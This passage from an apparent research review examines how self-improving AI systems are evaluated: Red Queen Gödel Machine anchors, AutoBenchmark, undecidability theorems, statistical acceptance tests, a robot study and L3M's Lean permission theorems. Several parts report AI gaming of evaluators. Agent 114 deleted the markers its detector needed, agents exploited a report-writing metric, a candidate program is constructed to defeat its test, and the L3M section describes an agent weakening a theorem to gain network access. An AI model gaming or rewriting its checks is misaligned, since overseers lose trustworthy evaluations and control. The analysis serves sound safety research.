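The anchor for reviewers is a set of 100 papers, half of which people had accepted. For graders of mathematical proofs, it is 100 human-graded proofs. For code reviewers on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, it is 114 pieces of code, half of which passed their task's tests.

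The comparison at a checkpoint is deliberately cautious, so a short lucky streak is not enough for an evaluator to win. An evaluator that has been right S times and wrong F times gets a score equal to the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how accurate it might really be. An evaluator that was right on 5 examples out of 5 scores 0.61, while one that was right on 45 out of 50 scores about 0.8.

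A meta-agent can rewrite the reviewer in its own workspace, but it can't change the frozen copy that is judging its writer or the labels in the anchor. It sees results only on training examples, which are separate from the examples the search uses to rank workspaces. Agent 114 had no such barrier between its own code and the markers its evaluator needed.

### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 9 of 10 papers by writer A, then a stricter reviewer takes over and accepts 4 of 10 by a new writer, B. If the system keeps A's old score, A ranks far above B, even though the strict reviewer might accept only 2 of A's 10. Amazon's team had a similar problem when it changed the embeddings behind its coherence score.

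Erasure removes A's score but keeps A in the archive, so the new reviewer can judge it later. The system records which evaluators each score depended on and erases only the scores that depended on the replaced one. A software test result, for example, stays valid whoever reviews the code. The remaining scores then follow the current criteria, so each epoch is an ordinary search with a fixed evaluator. The mathematical guarantees for such searches therefore apply within each epoch.

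Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *who evaluates the evaluator*, their informal account of the work, that erasing the old scores was the step that "turned out to matter most". In a control run that kept them, the rankings before and after each replacement of the evaluator were almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.90. When the researchers erased the scores, the correlation settled well below 1, though the best line of descent survived.

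That shows erasure lets a new evaluator change the ranking, but not that the new ranking is better. In a comparison using a cheaper model, the final reviewer agreed with 95.0 percent of the human decisions in the anchor with erasure and 92.9 percent without it. The margins of error were about 10 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The example of writers A and B is a stronger reason to erase the scores than this experiment.

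When scores are erased, the system has to test many agents again. To limit this retesting, the researchers double the interval between checkpoints, placing them after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a search of 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint comes after 8,192, and all the checkpoints together can erase at most 16,383 scores. Checkpoints after every 100 evaluations could erase about 750,000 in total.

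### Can small losses add up?

The system may sometimes promote a worse evaluator by mistake. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of Q is within η of the truth. Iacob and colleagues prove that

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

In the worst case, the system underrates the current evaluator by η and overrates the challenger by η. If η is 0.02, a current evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.800 might get an estimate of 0.780, while a challenger with a true accuracy of 0.761 gets 0.781. The system then adopts the challenger, and accuracy falls by 0.039, just under the limit of 2η, or 0.04.

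The proof shows that the winner at a checkpoint is within 2η of the best candidate there, whether or not that candidate is the current evaluator. If the original evaluator is still a candidate at the tenth replacement, the total loss relative to it is therefore at most 0.04, rather than the 0.40 that ten such mistakes in a row would seem to allow. Losses can accumulate only if the system drops old evaluators from the comparison. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps old workspaces in its archive, along with their results on the anchor. In the DeepSWE run, 11 replacements involved only 8 different reviewers, so some must have returned after being replaced.

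An error of 0.02 is optimistic, though. An evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 examples gets a cautious score of about 0.72, which is 0.08 too low, so the theorem would allow a loss of about 0.15. In practice, much of this error cancels when the candidates have similar accuracy and the system has tested them on the same number of examples.

Losses are harder to limit if the objective for the evaluator changes too. Iacob and colleagues changed it deliberately to correct a bias. The reviewer from their fixed-evaluator baseline accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After each replacement, they collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

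Q = ½ p₊ + ¼ p₋ + ¼ r,

where p₊ and p₋ are its accuracy on papers that people accepted and rejected, and r is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. Because the collection changes after each replacement, the limit on the loss becomes 2η + δ, where δ is the most that the change of collection can alter any reviewer's score. These δ terms can add up over several replacements. But r has a weight of only one quarter, and the anchor still determines the rest of the score.

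The reviewer that won under this rule accepted about 30 percent of AI-written papers and 32 percent of human ones, so the bias had largely gone. But its accuracy and acceptance rate on 100 test papers imply that it rejected more good human papers, 19 of the 50 that people had accepted, compared with 12 for the previous reviewer. No person had read the AI-written papers. The researchers decided that the rule should treat every accepted AI-written paper as a mistake, and the anchor could not provide a basis for that decision.

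### Results against a fixed evaluator

The main baseline searches in much the same way but never replaces its evaluator.

| Test | Fixed evaluator | Evaluator that can change | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | 68.8% (the same language model without any search) |
| Polyglot, tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% | |
| Papers accepted by a panel | 21.8% | 40.5% | |
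| Proofs, average score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 4.07 (a prover that people designed) |

The coding gains are small in absolute terms. DeepSWE has only 28 held-out tasks, so 82.1 percent is 23 tasks and 75.0 percent is 21. On Polyglot, the difference is 3 tasks out of 166. When the researchers let the language model reason for longer on DeepSWE, the new system stayed ahead by only one or two tasks. The new system had also used more tokens to find its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million.

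It is also unclear how much the changing reviewer contributed on DeepSWE. The search already used software tests to judge the coders, and the reviewer was supposed to provide a second opinion. But until the last replacement, every reviewer accepted over 80 percent of the code that failed the tests, so its verdicts contained almost no information. The final reviewer was much better, accepting 21 percent of failing code and 35 percent of passing code, but the system had already produced its best coder after three of the 11 replacements. The coder may have benefited in another way, since 83 percent of the accepted code changes modified either parts that the coder and reviewer shared or both of them.

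For proofs, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with a cheaper model to isolate the effect of replacing the evaluator. The full system produced a grader that agreed with human grades on 67.3 percent of 548 proofs. Two controls without replacement reached 56.0 and 65.7 percent. The controls differ from each other by 9.7 points, and the full system beats the better one by only 1.6, so it is difficult to attribute the improvement to replacement.

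The researchers also tested a changing evaluation on reward design, in which an agent writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward in all ten searches, and in five of them the researchers added obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. They then asked the best agent from each search to write rewards for a new task, jumping as high as possible. Agents from the searches with obstacles did better on average. This supports the idea that a test should get harder as agents improve, but the researchers wrote the schedule, and no challenger had to win a comparison. A fixed program scored the robot, so an agent could not raise the score by writing a generous reward function.

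### Winners that last for one epoch

A reviewer's accuracy on the anchor means the same thing throughout a search. Paper writers have no such anchor, because there is no list of correct papers. A writer's score is how often the current reviewer accepts its papers, and the system erases that score when the reviewer changes. A writer can therefore be the best of its epoch, but its score can't be compared across epochs. The same is true of provers, whose scores come from the current grader.

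The cheaper-model experiment shows how misleading such a comparison could be. The search with a fixed reviewer produced a writer that had all 75 of its test papers accepted, while the search that replaced its reviewer produced an acceptance rate of 90.1 percent. But the fixed reviewer agreed with 78.2 percent of the human decisions in the anchor, compared with 95.0 percent for the reviewer that replacement produced.

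To compare writers fairly, Iacob and colleagues used a fixed panel of four AI reviewers, each of which read 100 papers from every writer. On average, the panel accepted 40.5 percent of papers by the best writer from the search with replacement and 21.8 percent of the baseline's. That best writer came from a longer search, but another found at about the same cost as the baseline's reached 38.8 percent. One of the four reviewers came from the new system. Without that reviewer, the averages would be 43.7 and 25.7 percent, so the gain doesn't depend on it favoring the new system's papers.

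The result for proofs depends on whether the panel includes the grader that evolved alongside the new prover. With all three graders, the best new prover scored 4.33 out of 7 and the human-designed prover scored 4.07. The co-evolved grader gave its own prover almost a full point more than the rival. Without that grader, the new prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The other two graders still both rated the new prover above the fixed-evaluator baseline, which averaged 3.60. The test used only 20 problems, so none of these differences is certain.

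An outside panel avoids the problem of changing judges, but all its members are language models, and Rentschler and Roberts found that a model can learn to fool several judges at once. The panel members also had no common standard, and their acceptance rates for the same baseline writer's papers ranged from 1 to 64 percent. The writers started from the titles and abstracts of existing papers. A higher acceptance rate shows that AI reviewers found the results more convincing, but human experts would have to judge the papers' quality. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed.

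### What a small anchor can hold in place

Even a small anchor can be useful. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a metric from small detectors, each of which detects one kind of fault in an agent's work. The system tries combinations of detectors and favors those that agree with a reference set of only ten examples. A separate set, kept out of the search, serves as an audit. Agents that used this metric to improve themselves at writing code, querying databases and writing reports gained 88 to 110 percent as much as agents that used correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

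When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that checked nothing useful. Removing the rules for adding and retiring detectors didn't have this effect. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes such rules in more detail. A new criterion must be shown to apply to the task, respond to real failures and separate good work from bad. It then starts on probation and can become active, go dormant or be retired. These rules keep a list of criteria relevant as agents improve, but they can't replace a fixed reference.

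Ten examples did not prevent every failure. In the report-writing task, agents learned to exploit the metric, and a separate AI judge flagged the problem. The researchers added one detector to fix it. Afterwards, a judge that had been told the task preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 percent of the pairs where it had a preference.

A larger anchor has limits too. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that human decisions about papers are imperfect. Even a good anchor restricts evaluators to the distinctions its labels contain. If people had accepted papers mainly for fluent writing, the search would find reviewers that reward fluent writing, and every replacement would count as an improvement. Iacob and colleagues suggest using the anchor only as a safeguard and adding other objectives to it, as they did for AI-written papers,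 but someone then has to decide whether those objectives are right.

### An agent that writes the benchmark

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, the Meta team behind HackBench, went further with AutoBenchmark by asking an agent to create the whole test. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, decides what to measure, writes ten research tasks, and supplies a reference solution and grading criteria for each. Other agents, called solvers, then attempt the tasks. Muse Spark sees their work and scores, revises the tasks, and repeats this for ten rounds. Lower solver scores count as better, because a test that every solver passes can't distinguish between them.

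An agent could exploit that metric by writing tasks that are impossible to solve. To prevent this, Li and colleagues require the agent's reference solution to score at least 0.9 under the agent's own grading program before any solver starts. Five AI judges then check whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, whether it is correct, feasible and useful, and whether it is acceptable overall. If any judge rejects a version, the agent can't build on it. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility check. The agent went back to the third version and reached 43.5 three rounds later with a version that passed every check.

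The judges also found faults that the scores could not reveal. In one benchmark, the files given to the solvers contained the answers, which made the tasks look easy. In another, the agent cited a textbook chapter but saved only the home page of the university department that hosted it.

A benchmark might also be hard only for the solvers the agent practiced against. Li and colleagues therefore tested it on two other models and hid the results from the agent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning attempted every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempted only the version chosen at the end.

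| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed instructions and sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed instructions and sources | 52 | 84.4 |

Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can judge if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench has a model propose research ideas and penalizes any that earlier studies have shown to fail. Without help, the agent produced a test that Claude Opus 5 almost completely solved. With detailed human direction, it produced a version of Rebuttal Bench on which Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9, which left room for improvement but showed that many of the tasks were possible.

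The evidence is limited because only one run had no human direction, each benchmark had ten tasks, and each solver tried each task once per round. Failing one task instead of solving it perfectly lowers a solver's score by 10 points, more than the difference between Claude Opus 5's two scores on Graveyard Bench. The unaided agent also chose its own subject, so comparing its 98.0 with the 65.9 on Rebuttal Bench mixes the effect of human help with the effect of the topic. Comparing the two versions of Rebuttal Bench is fairer, but the detailed version came with both instructions and a selection of sources, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

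The safeguards are also less independent than they look, because the same model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and served as all five judges. It may have overlooked its own mistakes. A reference solution that passes the agent's grading program shows that the two are consistent, but both could be wrong. AutoBenchmark has no anchor like the Red Queen Gödel Machine's. A set of benchmarks that experts have already rated as good or bad could serve as one, and could at least show how often the judges approve a bad benchmark.

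People provided the direction instead, and could do so before or during a run. On a third benchmark, about finding errors that quietly spoil the training of a model, the agent had stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues split the run into two branches and, in one, told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete programs instead of excerpts, and test whether a repair restored the right behavior. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final benchmark from that branch and 88.1 on the one from the branch without advice. Both benchmarks were meant to measure the same ability, and the advice changed only how to measure it.

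## What an automatic acceptance test cannot guarantee

A system that rewrites itself needs a way to decide which rewrites to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmark scores, the Red Queen Gödel Machine compared new evaluators using human decisions as a reference, and AutoBenchmark relied on five AI judges. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can approve every genuine improvement and reject everything else if it must always reach a decision and work for all possible programs. The proof checker Lean verifies the paper's three main theorems. If time and the number of proposals are limited, a test can meet both conditions, but only for improvements in a score, which can rise while the agent gets worse.

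### False approvals and missed improvements

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program p, and a proposed update as a program q that would replace p. The test takes p and q as input, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q. Every program has a true score J, which may be impossible to compute.

- The test is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p). It never approves a change that isn't an improvement.
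- The test is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p). It never misses an improvement.

Either property is easy to get alone. A test that rejects everything is sound, and a test that accepts everything is complete.

In the first theorem, a program's score depends on what it does when run on the input 0. The score is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

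### A candidate that does the opposite

Suppose somebody has built a test that is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now write a candidate q that does the following:

1. It runs the test on p and q.
2. If the test accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the test rejects q, it outputs 1.

The test always finishes, so q does too. If the test accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the test was wrong to accept it. If the test rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the test missed an improvement. Both possible answers are wrong, so no sound and complete test exists.

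In the first step, q gives the test a copy of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem makes this possible, even though that copy would seem to need another copy inside it, and so on. For any program e, a programmer can mechanically write a second program, f(e), that runs the test on p and e and then does the opposite of what the result implies. By the theorem, for every mechanical rule for rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly like its own rewritten version, and for the rule f that program is q. Programs that print their own source code rely on the same principle.

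Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Better than p" is such a property. Their proof also produces a specific candidate that defeats the test, which they regard as the formal counterpart of an agent that games its evaluator. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior, such as its success rate on a benchmark, provided that one program can score higher than another.

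### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the test

Moser and colleagues also proved that no search can always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one, even if the search can read the code that generates the list. This task seems easier than testing because the search doesn't have to judge every candidate. In their construction, the first proposal is a program q that runs the search and checks whether it picked q. If so, q outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. Every later proposal is a copy of the old program. If the search picks q, then q outputs 0 and the search has picked a bad program. If the search picks a copy or reports that it found nothing, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement that the search missed.

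Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test tosses coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time, whatever the candidate q. If it never tosses more than 20 coins, there are about a million possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary program could run the test on q with every sequence and accept q if the test accepts it at least half the time. That program would be sound and complete, but by the first theorem, no such program exists.

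Keeping the test secret can stop a particular agent from building the candidate that defeats it, though that candidate still exists, and the agent may learn to predict the test by watching which of its proposals succeed. The theorems cover only procedures a computer can carry out, so they don't apply to a test that consults a person, and they leave open whether people would do better.

### What a time limit restores

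Real tests have time limits. Running a program for five steps shows whether it stops within five steps, as the Alignment Forum explainer *Rice's Theorem* points out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach, judging changes only by behavior within a fixed period.

Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. They also limit how many proposals the search considers and how long each one may take to generate. The search can then run each proposal for up to T steps and return the first that scores higher than the old program. It only picks a program with a higher bounded score, and it always finds one if the proposals include one.

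The search now handles the contrary candidate correctly. To do the opposite of what the search predicts, the candidate would have to run the whole search, including the step where the search runs the candidate. It can't finish this within T steps, so its bounded score is 0 and the search passes over it.

### Five accepted updates that make an agent worse

The guarantees now apply to the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show how far it can diverge from the true score. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually completes, and its bounded score is the number it completes before the time limit. The first version completes all ten tasks but takes too long on each. Each update makes the agent fast at one task but causes it to fail another.

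| Accepted updates | Completed in time | Completed too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates, and the agent ends up completing half as many tasks as before. None of these programs refers to itself or to the test. The construction needs only a gap between the two scores and a series of proposals that exploit it.

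In this example, the damage is limited because a program that completes a task in time also completes it eventually, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded one. After the fifth update both scores are 5, so any further update that the test accepts must raise the true score to at least 6. But a single update could do more harm than these five together, because the test would also accept a direct change from the first version to one that completes one task quickly and fails the other nine. Many metrics don't guarantee even a minimum true score. Amazon's weighted coherence, for example, kept rising as the book clusters became useless.

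Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit. In this example, a limit slightly more than twice the original would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the scores could diverge if an agent adapted to the schedule of these checks.

### How much the theorems rule out

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI able to run arbitrary programs. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had answered a similar argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers only need to understand the programs they build. A program that prints "I am not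 dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and writing one that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the theorem but proposes building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, so that nobody has to test an arbitrary one.

This reply is convincing about the first theorem. Few real proposals contain a copy of the test applied to them, and a sound test is safe against one that does. A sound test must reject the contrary candidate, which then behaves well, so the only loss is a missed improvement. The reply is less reassuring about the gap between scores. Agent 114, for instance, evaded its detector by deleting markers, which required no self-reference.

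One way to get a sound test is to demand a proof with each proposal, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a test must miss infinitely many improvements. For their simple score, though, the missed cases all involve an old program that runs forever, which can be impossible to prove. If the old program stops with a wrong answer and the new one stops with the right answer, a record of both runs is a proof. (This is consistent with the first theorem, since the test may go on rejecting a candidate until somebody supplies the proof.)

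Proofs are rarely available for learning systems, so researchers have used statistical tests instead. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If the total risk is set at 5 percent, one schedule allows 2.5 percent on the first test, 0.83 percent on the second and 0.42 percent on the third, and the total never exceeds 5 percent however many tests follow. Later proposals therefore need stronger evidence. The guarantee also requires that no change can rewrite the evaluator or the record of how much risk has been used.

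Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured the downside of such caution. They had agents revise their own prompts, memory and workflows on three benchmarks with two language models, for 30 rounds and five runs each. A greedy test accepted any change that raised the validation score. Their own test, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. The table shows averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model, with improvement measured on held-out examples.

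| Test | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Improvements accepted | Final gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel machine (Hoeffding version) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel machine (Bernstein version) | None accepted | 0% | 0 |

The strictest tests were sound in practice but almost useless, because in 900 rounds one version accepted three changes and the other accepted none. The greedy test was wrong nearly half the time, but it also accepted many more good changes, so it ended only about one point behind TRUST. Its agents suffered larger setbacks along the way, with an average worst drop of 5.0 points compared with 0.05.

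TRUST's formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. At the settings Gao and colleagues used, up to 30 percent of accepted changes could be expected to lower the score by ten points or more, and smaller losses don't count as errors. Like the statistical Gödel machine, TRUST takes the score as given, so neither method can detect when the score no longer reflects the objective.

### A robot that could not see its evaluator

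In a November 2026 experiment, Yang and Xu used an evaluator that the improving system could not reach (*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*). A language model controlled a simulated robot arm that moved objects around a table. The model's weights stayed the same, and the improvement procedure could rewrite only two parts of the text the model reads: general rules, which could not contain numbers, and facts about the robot, each of which had to cite a measurement. The procedure kept a new version only if it succeeded in at least three more of 72 validation attempts and touched the table no more often.

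The procedure could not read, train on or modify the evaluator, which consisted of 99 attempts at eleven kinds of task that the robot had never practised. With the starting text, the robot succeeded in 42 attempts. An early version of the procedure kept no changes, but in five runs of later versions, the robot succeeded in 60 to 84 attempts with the final texts.

A simpler procedure kept every change. In its third round, its success rate on the training tasks was still rising while its score from the independent evaluator halved. After four rounds it succeeded in only 24 of 99 attempts. The pattern matches the constructed ten-task example, but here it arose in an actual experiment and for a different reason, because the rules had become too specific to the training tasks. The simpler procedure also lacked several safeguards besides the validation requirement. In a single run where Yang and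 Xu removed only that requirement, the full procedure still reached 70, so the requirement was probably not the main protection.

The robot was scored under a limit of 14 requests to the language model per attempt. Without a limit, it had solved 47 of 51 tasks in a pilot test using the starting text. Most of the improvement came from packing more robot movements into each request. With a limit of 20 requests, the robot succeeded in 68 of 99 attempts using the starting text, and in 83 to 89 using three of the improved texts. These texts still did better overall under the higher limit, but their advantage was smaller. The gain also depended on the model. Another language model succeeded in 13 attempts with one of the improved texts, compared with 21 with the starting text.

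Yang and Xu graded the system on the L0 to L5 scale proposed in *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that it had reached L3, which means lasting improvement that carries over to new tasks. The next level, L4, requires a system to improve its own improvement procedure. At first, the model filled its instructions for writing rules with advice specific to this robot, and none of these rewrites helped. After Yang and Xu required instructions that would suit any robot, the system adopted one rewrite. They then ran the old and new instructions three times each. The texts produced with the new instructions succeeded in 229 of 297 attempts, compared with 166 for the old. But results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

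L5 requires an independent evaluator to verify such a gain, and Yang and Xu had decided in advance that the new instructions must not lead to more unsafe attempts. The arm touched the table in two held-out attempts with the new instructions and in none with the old, so they did not claim L5. Two contacts are too few to show that the new instructions were more dangerous. Across the whole study, though, all seven held-out contacts occurred with improved texts and involved the same part of one finger, which sat 12 millimeters below the point that the robot's tools report. The procedure could add only facts that the tools had measured, so it could not add this offset. Yang and Xu recommend a fixed limit in the software that moves the arm.

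The procedure had no access to the evaluator, but its designers did, and they revised the procedure twice after seeing held-out results. The best evidence therefore comes from the six new runs, which used a frozen procedure. Four of them gained 24 to 42 successes on the evaluator, and the other two kept the starting text.

### Changing the theorem instead of the program

An agent that must prove its changes safe can also gain by making the theorem easier to prove. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *L3M*, which describes software they developed at Amazon for running AI agents. L3M is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and its code includes theorems about its security checks. One theorem is that a new agent gets no permissions that the agent creating it lacks. If a change to the code makes this false, the program no longer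 builds. Agents can add their own tools, but a tool can use only the permissions its author already has.

This protection fails if the agent can edit the theorem. Suppose an agent told to make the permission check faster adds to the theorem the assumption that the new agent has no network access, then deletes the network part of the check. The weaker theorem would be true and the program would build, but a new agent could now get network access that its parent lacked. Eisenach and colleagues warn that an optimizing agent could gain by weakening a theorem, adding an assumption or changing the evaluator. They recommend that someone other than the agent hold the theorems and evaluation criteria, under separate permissions, and judge every candidate against them, checking also which assumptions its proofs use.

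Freezing every theorem wouldn't work either, because some need correcting. The simplest rule for a family of agents would be that no descendant has permissions beyond those recorded for the first agent. That rule is false in L3M, because each new agent legitimately gets access to its parent's own work, which the first agent's record doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues proved a version that allows for this access. Lean would accept either an honest correction or a harmful weakening as long as it was true, so someone who understands the theorem's purpose has to tell them apart.

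Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gains from self-improvement in L3M, so their recommendation remains untested there. They did measure the effect of the restrictions on 37 command-line tasks. Agents limited to actions that the system could undo or had bounded in advance solved 27.0 percent within three attempts, compared with 41.7 percent when they could also run shell commands. The theorems cover only what an agent is able to do, so a change could satisfy all of them and still make the agent worse at its work.
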